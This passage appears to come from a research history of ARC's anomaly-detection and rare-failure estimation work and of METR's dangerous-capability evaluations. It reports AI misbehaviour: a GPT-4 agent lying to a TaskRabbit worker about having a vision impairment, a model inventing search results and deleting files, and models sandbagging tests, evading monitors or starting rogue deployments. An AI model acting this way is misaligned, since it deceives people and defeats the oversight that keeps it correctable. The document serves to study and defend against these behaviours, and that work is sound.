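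Christiano hoped that anomaly detection would also catch a deceptive model. A model with a hidden goal might answer honestly in training in order to survive, so its answers would vary from question to question with its beliefs about the world. If it then lied in use to help a robot rebellion, its answers would vary with its strategy instead, and a detector might notice the change even though the same parts of the network were active. Developers could shut the model down and retrain it on the case that raised the alarm. He acknowledged that this would not be enough if the shutdown itself would be disastrous.

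Filan, who interviewed Xu about the method in 2023, said that one of its core problems was relating mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, expanded on this problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A model that schemes for power behaves well in training because that serves its long-term aim, and betrays its developers for the same reason. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to avoid constant false alarms, it may also cover the betrayal.

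He also imagined a robber who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which the AI defeats with a swarm of its own. He doubted that any rule would accept this defence as normal and still reject tampering. His colleagues agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but thought they would be rarer than he did, while he expected trouble whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill.

Matolcsi also doubted the proposal to use several sensors. One version removes part of the AI's plan and checks whether the sensors still agree, because incomplete tampering leaves one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty stand. But if the robber is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, an incomplete defence produces the same disagreement, and the detector would flag an honest AI. ARC had no answer to this case.

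He thought even ARC's simplified test case looked hopeless in its worst form. In this test case, developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and want a quick way to check whether the two would agree. In his chess example, the slow model is a program that searches every possible continuation and the fast one is a neural network. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search. He was worried less by any single objection than by the fact that nobody knew what the algorithms would look like.

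Experiments were easier to set up for anomaly detection than for ELK. Christiano recommended *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that researchers train a model to show when an input contains a particular trigger. The detector has to recognize those inputs, and researchers can immediately check whether it does. He also suggested distinctions that arise naturally in language models. For instance, when a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the model may lack the fact, or it may predict that the character wouldn't know it.

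Mallen and colleagues' detector could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's, an encouraging early result. Johnston and colleagues (2025) then tried many detectors on models of this type in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers concluded that the techniques may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

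These detectors measure how far a model's activations stray from normal. ARC wanted a detector that compares the reasons for a model's behavior, and it hasn't found one. In ARC's 2026 account of its agenda, Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as an optional ingredient. He writes that if it worked, it would solve both deception and the exploitation of flawed rewards. But nobody has stated this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer writes, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". He doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside for now.

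This is a disappointing result for what had been the centre of ARC's plan for ELK. ARC's remaining work on explanations could still make the idea workable, but four years after Christiano proposed it, there is no algorithm to support his "tentatively optimistic" judgment.

### Counting surprises

Researchers who look for explanations also need a way to tell a good one from a bad one. In June 2024 Hilton proposed *surprise accounting* in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It measures surprise in bits. Correctly predicting one toss of a fair coin is worth one bit of surprise, and predicting ten tosses is worth ten. The score of an explanation is

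total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts how many details of the explanation just happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems once we accept the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

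| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of its four possible inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the bottom half follow a pattern fixed by the top half | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse | 23 | 0 | 23 |

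The pattern of NOT gates barely improves the score by itself. Combined with the last observation, it implies that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. Hilton had built the circuit that way, so he had good reason to think no better explanation existed.

Under this method, a long list of facts is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorized them, if nothing shorter accounts for its behaviour. ARC hoped to set up a general explanation with adjustable parts and tune them by gradient descent to lower the total surprise. This would probably have to happen while the network was training, so that the explanation could account for everything that training added to the network, including any backdoor.

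But the totals depend on what the circuit is compared with. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit only if the comparison treats AND and OR as equally likely. ARC told a reader that the choice of comparison was somewhat arbitrary and that the problem remained unresolved. Choosing a natural comparison is probably harder for a large neural network than for a circuit with a few kinds of gate.

### Failures too rare to sample

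In 2022 Christiano and colleagues had also suggested using heuristic explanations to estimate the risk of failures that testing would miss. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests have a 0.1 percent chance of including such an input. If people then use the model a billion times, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. A million tests also can't reliably distinguish this model from one that fails on one input in a trillion, since they will almost always find no failures in either.

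The danger grows if the inputs change after training. Attackers search for inputs that break a model, and a deceptive model might watch for signs that training is over. To test for this, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that developers choose a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however tiny, to anything the model might encounter in use, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic across that distribution. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could never satisfy it by accident.

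As a much simpler stand-in, their experiments estimated the probability that a small language model would choose one particular word, or fragment of a word, as the next one. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random text of eight kinds, such as strings of computer code, Spanish words and text in capitals. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked 256 targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then run the model only 65,536 times. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would produce a one-in-a-million target at least once only about 6 percent of the time.

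Two of the four methods use *importance sampling*, which deliberately draws inputs that make the event likely and then corrects for having done so:

probability of the event = average of [p(x) / q(x)] over the inputs drawn, counting only those where the event happens

Here p(x) is the normal probability of an input x, and q(x) is its probability in the altered mix. Suppose the event happens exactly when a certain word appears, normally once in 1,000 inputs. If the researchers make the word appear in half of the inputs, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 500 hits. Each hit counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the average over all 1,000 inputs is about 0.001, the correct probability.

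The other two methods extrapolate from the network's activations on ordinary inputs instead of looking for inputs that trigger the event. One of them, *quadratic logit decomposition*, applies the presumption of independence directly. It splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. From 65,536 real runs it gets about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to observe events as rare as one in a billion.

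| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, one position at a time | Makes each word likelier according to how much it favours the target on average | Better of the two importance-sampling methods on smaller models |
| Importance sampling by random walk | Changes one word at a time and drifts towards whole inputs that favour the target | Better of the two on larger models, where combinations of words matter more |
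| Quadratic logit decomposition | Recombines the parts of real activations | Worse than both kinds of importance sampling |
| Bell curve | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score | Barely better than giving the same best guess for every target |

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is now the true probability of the event and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores about 6.7 and one ten times too high scores about 1.4, so the method that underrates a danger pays more.

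The method closest to ARC's own ideas therefore lost to a more familiar one. Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop activation-based methods, for a reason the experiment couldn't test. Importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the failure. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the scrambled bits as random. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to *adversarial training*, the existing practice of searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and training on them. Lowering an activation-based estimate would be a new way to make failures rarer.

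The argument is sound, but it depends on dangerous models behaving more like hash functions than like the small models in the experiment. The setting was also far from real use, since Wu and Hilton studied single words that a simple filter could block, and the behaviour people worry about would probably involve long stretches of text or action.

Later work found weaknesses in both families. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. Methods that assume independence tend to overestimate, because uncorrelated activations can still depend on each other, especially when a few of them take extreme values. The paper's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, it might split a one-in-a-billion event into nine successive steps, each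 with a one-in-ten probability that is high enough to estimate.

### Why ARC expected this to work

ARC turned to heuristic explanations partly because it judged that every regularity has an explanation of some kind. Christiano and colleagues imagined mathematicians checking ever larger primes and finding that twin pairs had stopped. They thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence, and asked whether some argument would always account for it. They described the idea as "everything happens for a reason", and ARC later called it the no-coincidence principle. Christiano and colleagues expected that proving it for any interesting estimator would be difficult or impossible.

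For neural networks, the principle would mean that if a model behaves in some unexpected way, something about its weights explains why. ARC needs such explanations to exist and to be findable, and Christiano's "good chance" of failure was about whether anyone can find them.

ARC also judged that *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside networks, might not scale if people have to understand the results. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it wasn't clear whether all models work in ways that people can follow, or even what "understanding" means. An explanation that a program can use might avoid the problem.

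They also judged that proofs about large networks were out of reach. They gave the example of a frictionless table with 15 balls that all start on the left half. If we treat the balls as independent, we can quickly work out that after 20 seconds each is about equally likely to be on either side. But a proof has to rule out every exception, such as balls that travel straight up and down and never leave the left half. In a large enough system, it would even have to show that nothing resembling life evolves among the balls.

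Hilton found more direct evidence in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and other researchers. They proved several guarantees about the accuracy of one small network. Checking every possible input gave the tightest guarantee but the longest proof, and shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. ARC's Gabriel Wu then wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees did. Hilton thought this was because a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of every stray interaction in the network, even those unrelated to the behaviour. Better tools for finding proofs would only partly help. However, the comparison involved only one tiny network, and the heuristic estimate, though more accurate, offers no certainty.

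One of ARC's reasons for choosing this work didn't depend on how hard alignment is. Christiano and colleagues expected easy early gains because much less research had gone into formalizing deductive guesses than into formalizing learning from examples. They gave no percentages for these judgments, although Christiano had readily given odds in 2021.

### Critics of the foundations

Hilton's 2024 overview of ARC's research put heuristic explanations at the root of a diagram, with anomaly detection, rare-output estimation and ELK branching from them. A commenter compared this to Stephen Wolfram's belief that cellular automata, which are simple grid-based programs, will lead to a theory of all physics, since Wolfram could draw a similar diagram with cellular automata at the root. The commenter thought independence assumptions were worth studying, but saw no results showing that the best account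 of a neural network would use them. The commenter thought it would be more useful to ask which assumptions work in practice, such as what kind of independence in an image generator produces the random texture of a cat's fur.

ARC accepted much of this in its reply. It defended the broad claim that researchers should look for mathematical explanations of networks, but conceded that it had probably concentrated too much on the most specific version of its programme. It also argued that interpretability had so far had very little success in beating simpler methods at practical tasks. The commenter answered that by this standard Darwin would have earned no credit until his ideas helped people breed better crops.

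*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* comes from a critic who had spent about three months at ARC on a work trial and left unconvinced. He had thought that ARC was conflating statistical guesses with logical proofs, two unrelated things that both happen to turn up in number theory. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson convinced him that ARC's question was a real one. If a circuit never outputs a certain string, which would be astronomically unlikely for a random function, the reason might be a short logical fact about the circuit's last step or a statistical fact about how its parts were chosen. A complete list of such reasons requires a single system that includes both kinds.

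His remaining doubts were about the limits of the answer. Any sufficiently powerful system of logic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some reasons will stay hidden. Cryptographers can also build programs whose surprising behaviour has a perfectly good reason that nobody can find without a secret key. ARC's methods would not expose a deceptive AI that hid its plans this way, at least to someone who saw only the finished network. He also thought ARC's results were not yet exciting enough to show that the field would be productive, and he advised its researchers to spend less time on universal questions of logic and more on particular systems.

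## The evaluations team that became METR

While ARC's theorists looked for explanations that would work for any network, another team at ARC tested particular models. Beth Barnes, who had worked on the debate experiments at OpenAI, left the company in 2022 and started this team, ARC Evals, to test whether the newest models can do dangerous things. According to ARC Evals, Barnes ran the project, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky advised it, and it was "largely siloed" from ARC's other work. The team could begin without a solution to ELK or any view about worst cases.

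### Testing whether a model can copy itself

Barnes explained her reasoning in early 2023. She thought that if a company ever built an AI that endangered humanity, it probably wouldn't do so on purpose. Its staff would wrongly believe that the system was safe, or they would know it was risky and go ahead because they expected a rival to do something dangerous anyway. An accurate test would correct the mistaken belief. If the test was also specific enough to write into an agreement, it would relieve some of the pressure to compete, since every company could promise to take the same precautions if its AI got the same result.

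The team began with *autonomous replication*, the ability of an AI to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Barnes picked it because many plausible disasters with the next few generations of models seemed to include a stage like this. Thieves might steal a model's weights, for example, or an agent might go unnoticed among a company's millions of customers. She also expected this ability to appear before more extreme ones, because a model that can't add a small feature to its own program without breaking it is unlikely to redesign itself. She acknowledged that the test would miss other dangers, such as a model that can't run a server but can help someone make a biological weapon.

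A language model only produces text, so the researchers wrote a program that carried out its written commands. A typical test went like this:

1. The researchers describe the available tools and set a task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on a server.
2. The model writes its next action. It can run code, control a web browser, reason in writing, or hand part of the task to a fresh copy of itself.
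3. A researcher checks the action. If it is safe and legal, the program carries it out and returns the result. Otherwise the researcher makes up a realistic result. An email to a stranger, for instance, goes to a member of the team, who replies in the stranger's place.
4. When the model gets stuck, the researchers adjust the instructions or correct the mistake, and see how much further it gets.

The last step shows how far a model is from succeeding. A model that finishes the task after three corrections is much closer than one that runs into five new problems.

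Barnes described a task attempted by text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models. The model had to change its own program so that the instructions would show how much more text it could take in. It sensibly delegated the search for the relevant code to a second copy. The search found nothing, but the second copy reported some matches and invented a summary of them, which the first copy then had to work from. The same model also tended to delete every file on the server it was running on.

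These tests were slow, and they depended on the judgment of the people running them. Barnes didn't worry much about the cost, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could reasonably spend a few percent of that on checking for catastrophic risks. She found the subjectivity harder to deal with, since companies wouldn't want to bind themselves to an auditor's opinion. Her answer was to write down what the human tester does in as much detail as possible.

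The tests could also do harm by teaching people how to build more dangerous agents, so by default the team didn't publish the techniques it discovered. ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* describes a group of outsiders who would advise on the team's riskiest work. The committee couldn't overrule the team, but it could criticize the team's decisions in public.

### GPT-4 and Claude

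OpenAI and Anthropic let the team test early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR's *Research* dates the first public account of that work to 17 March 2023, the week both models came out. The researchers could give the models instructions and tools but could not fine-tune them (train them further to get better at the tasks). They concluded that the models weren't capable of autonomous replication. Later that year ARC Evals wrote that even the best public models seemed unable to take fairly basic steps towards it. The team added that its tests weren't yet robust and that it hadn't completed what it would consider an authoritative evaluation of any model.

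An agent running on GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the agent claimed to have a vision impairment. The exchange attracted more attention than the team had expected. It shows that the model could deceive someone to complete a task, but because humans helped with the practical steps, it is weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

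Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, including Barnes and Christiano, gave a fuller account in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They extended the definition to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes coping with new obstacles in the outside world. Their agents attempted twelve tasks and completed only the easiest. They thought it highly unlikely that casual users of these models could come close to the threshold without fine-tuning.

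Their results also showed how quickly such a finding can go out of date. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released completed three more tasks than the early version. The researchers expected that fine-tuning could make agents substantially more competent, even if developers did it for another purpose. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes an independent attempt in which an agent completed every task the original agents had. It also created a Bitcoin wallet, which they had failed to do, but did worse at setting up another language model. The agent's builder was sure that better instructions and tools would improve it further, and warned that neither set of results put an upper limit on the risk from any model.

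### Tying precautions to test results

A test can prevent harm only if someone has decided how to respond to the result, so ARC Evals proposed safety standards that companies could adopt voluntarily. If a model proved able to replicate, for example, its developer would have to protect it well against theft, monitor it closely enough to notice unintended actions, and show that it reliably did what its users and developers intended.

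This idea grew into *responsible scaling policies*. A developer with such a policy states in advance which abilities its current precautions can handle, and commits to improving those precautions before going further. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and ARC Evals published its own description of the approach on the 26th. By February 2025, according to METR's *Updates*, Amazon, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had also published safety policies.

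Barnes had hoped that friendly companies would adopt good standards voluntarily and that governments would then make them compulsory, because busy officials welcome work that others have already done. The companies did adopt policies, which supports the first part of her plan. But a developer that writes its own policy chooses its thresholds and decides when it has reached them, and she had wanted a standard that bound every company equally.

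### The separation from ARC

ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a separate non-profit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. The only reason METR gives in its dated announcements is that its "incubation period" at ARC was coming to an end. ARC gives no reason on its own page, which describes a programme of theoretical research and refers anyone looking for ARC Evals to METR.

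Neither organization mentioned the difficulty of alignment, and nothing in their statements suggests that Barnes had given up on theory or that Christiano had come to doubt testing. A plausible reason for the split, though this is an inference, is that a small group of mathematicians had little work in common with a growing team that negotiated with companies for access to unreleased models. The two groups were already working apart.

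### The judgment behind evaluations

The case for evaluations assumes that people can measure danger before it becomes acute and that developers or governments will act on the results. Barnes left the difficulty of alignment out of her argument. In 2023 her team wasn't relying on models to refuse dangerous tasks, because the models couldn't complete them. She expected alignment to become part of the safety case later, when models were so capable that only their good behaviour would prevent harm.

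Evaluations could therefore be worth doing whether alignment turned out to be easy or hard, but their value depends on how hard it is. If alignment were easy, a delay would do some harm and little good. If it were nearly impossible, a short delay would only postpone the disaster. Barnes hoped that testing might give researchers about an extra year with already very capable models, which they could study and use for alignment work. This would help most if the remaining problems took about a year of such work to solve. She wasn't sure exactly how evaluations would make a difference, but was more confident that something in this direction would be useful.

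Christiano had given rough figures for the second expectation in December 2022, in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company.

| What he estimated | Christiano's figure |
|---|---|
| Share of total investment that would go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked | 5–50% |
| Delay if the risks looked significant but subtle | 3–6 months |
| Delay in his typical picture of a future that was going badly | 1–2 years |
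| Chance that researchers could study deceptive alignment in the laboratory in advance, if it became a problem | above 50% |

If total spending stayed the same, the top of this range (half of spending for two years) would pay for eighty times as much alignment work as the bottom (5 percent for three months). Christiano thought political and institutional obstacles would make delays of more than one or two years hard to achieve. His upper figures are consistent with Barnes's hope of a year, but his lower ones are much shorter.

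Alfour agreed that concern inside the leading companies would cause some delay. But he expected only 1 to 5 percent of investment to go to alignment, and he doubted that money could easily buy useful research, because funders can't tell which work is good.

They disagreed more about whether warnings would come. Christiano expected dangerous behaviour to show up in small experiments first, and thought some demonstrations would be alarming enough to move the leading developers. In his example, an AI misbehaves a little and its overseer corrects it. A more capable version behaves perfectly until it can disable the overseer, then does so. Alfour didn't think laboratory results would persuade people, and expected a capable AI in the real world to wait until it thought it could win.

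Christiano recognized several ways his hopes could fail. Developers might accept the evidence but find the problem hard to fix or the risk hard to estimate, and so delay only briefly. Deception might appear without warning in the laboratory. Human feedback might also keep AI systems behaving well until they surpassed the people judging them, so that failures would begin only then.

His optimism about measurement is consistent with the ELK report, where he had looked for methods that work even when experiments on weaker systems give no warning. He thought such warnings were likely, and the evaluations work relied on them, but for ELK he wanted an approach that didn't need them.

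### How long a task can a model finish?

As models improved, METR needed a more general measure than a list of steps towards replication. In 2025 it introduced the *time horizon*. Researchers give a model many software tasks and estimate how long a human expert would need for each. They then fit a curve to the results, so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time an expert would need, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks of 5 hours 20 minutes and four times out of five on tasks of 42 minutes, which makes b about 0.68. The formula then gives it a 66 percent chance on a two-hour task and a 32 percent chance on a sixteen-hour one.

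| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
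| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | probably at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The lengths measure human working time, so a model may finish a twelve-hour task much faster. METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

The pace surprised METR's own staff. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at about twelve hours, and she decided that her forecasts had been much too conservative. She also cautioned against taking the twelve-hour figure literally, because the test suite had few very long tasks and the researchers had often guessed how long a person would need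 for them. The model also succeeded at nearly all the tasks, so the suite could barely distinguish it from a better model. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its best-known measure reached its limit in the spring of 2026, while models were still improving quickly. This is a problem for the first expectation behind evaluations, because people can still tell that capabilities are growing but find it harder to say how close a model is to a particular danger.

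### Inside Anthropic

METR also began to look directly inside AI companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without the company's knowledge. Three years earlier, the team's argument for safety had been that models couldn't do this.

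From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

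The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in the rate, and other causes contributed the rest.

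This estimate mattered because Anthropic's scaling policy had a threshold for it. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), under the version in force since July, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

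In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold and said it based this on what it expected from future models.

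METR had detected a change, and within days the developer accepted that its own policy applied. That is better evidence for Barnes's approach than anything available in 2023. It is less clear whether such a result slows anyone down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) noted that Anthropic was speeding up despite calls from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down. At twice the old pace, a six-month delay gives up as much progress as a year's delay would have before, so a company has more to lose by stopping.

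Christiano now thinks there is much less time for warnings to work. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he predicted in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he called for a pause. If he is right, the one-to-two-year delay he once expected in a bad case would be longer than the time left, and the three to six months in the subtle case would take up much of that time.

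### Is METR independent?

One early critic objected to calling METR independent. Karnofsky, who advised the team while it was testing Anthropic's models, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, had recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022. Barnes and Christiano had also both worked at OpenAI, the other company whose models the team was testing.

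METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. It has also published criticism of the companies it works with, which an evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would have little reason to do. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

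Companies that give METR access still have a great deal of control over what it publishes. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment, and suggested that Congress should obtain the full version.

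Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR has to trust much of what the companies show it. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

### What a failed test proves

A model that fails a dangerous task in testing may still be able to complete it, because the testers may have used the wrong instructions or tools. The extra tasks that the released GPT-4 completed, and the independent agent's Bitcoin wallet, are small examples. Barnes's response was to look for a safety margin by correcting the model's mistakes during a test, and to fine-tune models on the tasks whenever developers allowed it. She also wanted to test at short intervals during training, so that new abilities would not go unnoticed between model generations. These steps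 make a surprise less likely, but how much less depends on the testers' effort and access.

A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly. In 2023 Barnes thought fine-tuning would deal with this for some time, because a model would have to be extremely capable to resist being trained to do well. She was also willing to argue that a model could not plan such a deception.

In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR (2025) checked more directly for deliberate underperformance by reading some of the model's written reasoning and asking OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances about how it had trained the model. METR also found evidence that automated monitors detect reasoning more reliably when it is more complex. This helps if a deception is so complicated that the model has to write down its plan, but not if the model can work it out without writing anything. In 2026 METR staff found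 new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, so suspicious behaviour may escape notice even when it leaves a trace.

Barnes could set alignment aside in 2023 because the models were too weak to be dangerous. In late 2025, METR planned to start work in 2026 on safety cases that rest on a model's alignment (METR, 2025). A deceptive model could also get good test scores, so for these cases testers also need some way to find out why the model behaves well. ARC's theorists had been working on that problem separately since before the two groups split.

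## Estimating network behaviour without sampling, 2025 and 2026

ARC's search for the reasons behind a model's good behaviour was based on the idea that everything happens for a reason. Researchers outside ARC were divided over this intuition, and nobody could settle the question while the idea stayed informal. In 2025 ARC tried to state it precisely enough that someone could disprove it.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

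The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10 percent, for example, we would expect there to be an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

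The circuits take in 3n bits and put out 3n bits. The coincidence, written P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. Take n = 10. About a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit C scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 cases. The chance of finding none is roughly

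(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

or about one in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. A circuit can still have the property for a simple reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit always turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking algorithm V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice π, such that

- if P(C) is true, some π of reasonable length makes V accept C;
- for 99 percent of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

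"Reasonable length" means that the advice grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. V is like a proof checker, except that it may occasionally accept a circuit that lacks the property. If the 99 percent were 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every "no" answer to a problem in NP also has a short proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, so allowing the 1 percent of errors is important.

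ARC first tried a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. But V wouldn't need an explanation, because it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. Many kinds of random circuit also output the same bit every time, so the property wouldn't be surprising.

ARC wrote that it would want to know if the conjecture is false, because it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction. A refutation would therefore be more informative to ARC than a confirmation, especially since the conjecture could be true because of some V whose advice has nothing to do with the circuit's structure. ARC also thinks the usual axioms of mathematics probably can't prove the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger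 versions of itself. Anyone who accepts that assumption could refute the conjecture by refuting one of those versions.

### Why sampling became the test

Even if explanations exist, researchers need a way to tell whether they have found a good enough one. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman writes that ARC previously had no benchmark for its estimates. ARC now compares them with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

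Neyman starts from a simple alignment plan in which developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that trigger it, and train the model to avoid such outputs. This requires knowing how often catastrophes happen, and sampling is impractical when they are rare. Suppose that the detector fires only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one in a million inputs, and that someone who has studied the network knows they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ random runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million.

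*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, an account by a visiting physicist, compares this with how engineers calculate how a bridge will stand up to heat, traffic and storms, rather than relying on the fact that bridges seldom collapse.

The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that knowing a network's structure should never leave an estimator worse off than sampling. In its main form, it says that every network design has an estimator G. For any weights θ, there is an explanation π, about as long as the weights or shorter, that lets G meet these conditions at any precision ε:

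- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Over random questions about the network, G's average squared error is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output.
- G is mechanistic, so it never assumes that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G gets as much time as 10,000 runs take and must be at least as accurate as the average of 10,000 random outputs. The principle uses random questions because an explanation written for one question could contain the answer. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't fully precise, though Neyman says ARC's opinions about what qualifies are strong enough to guide its research.

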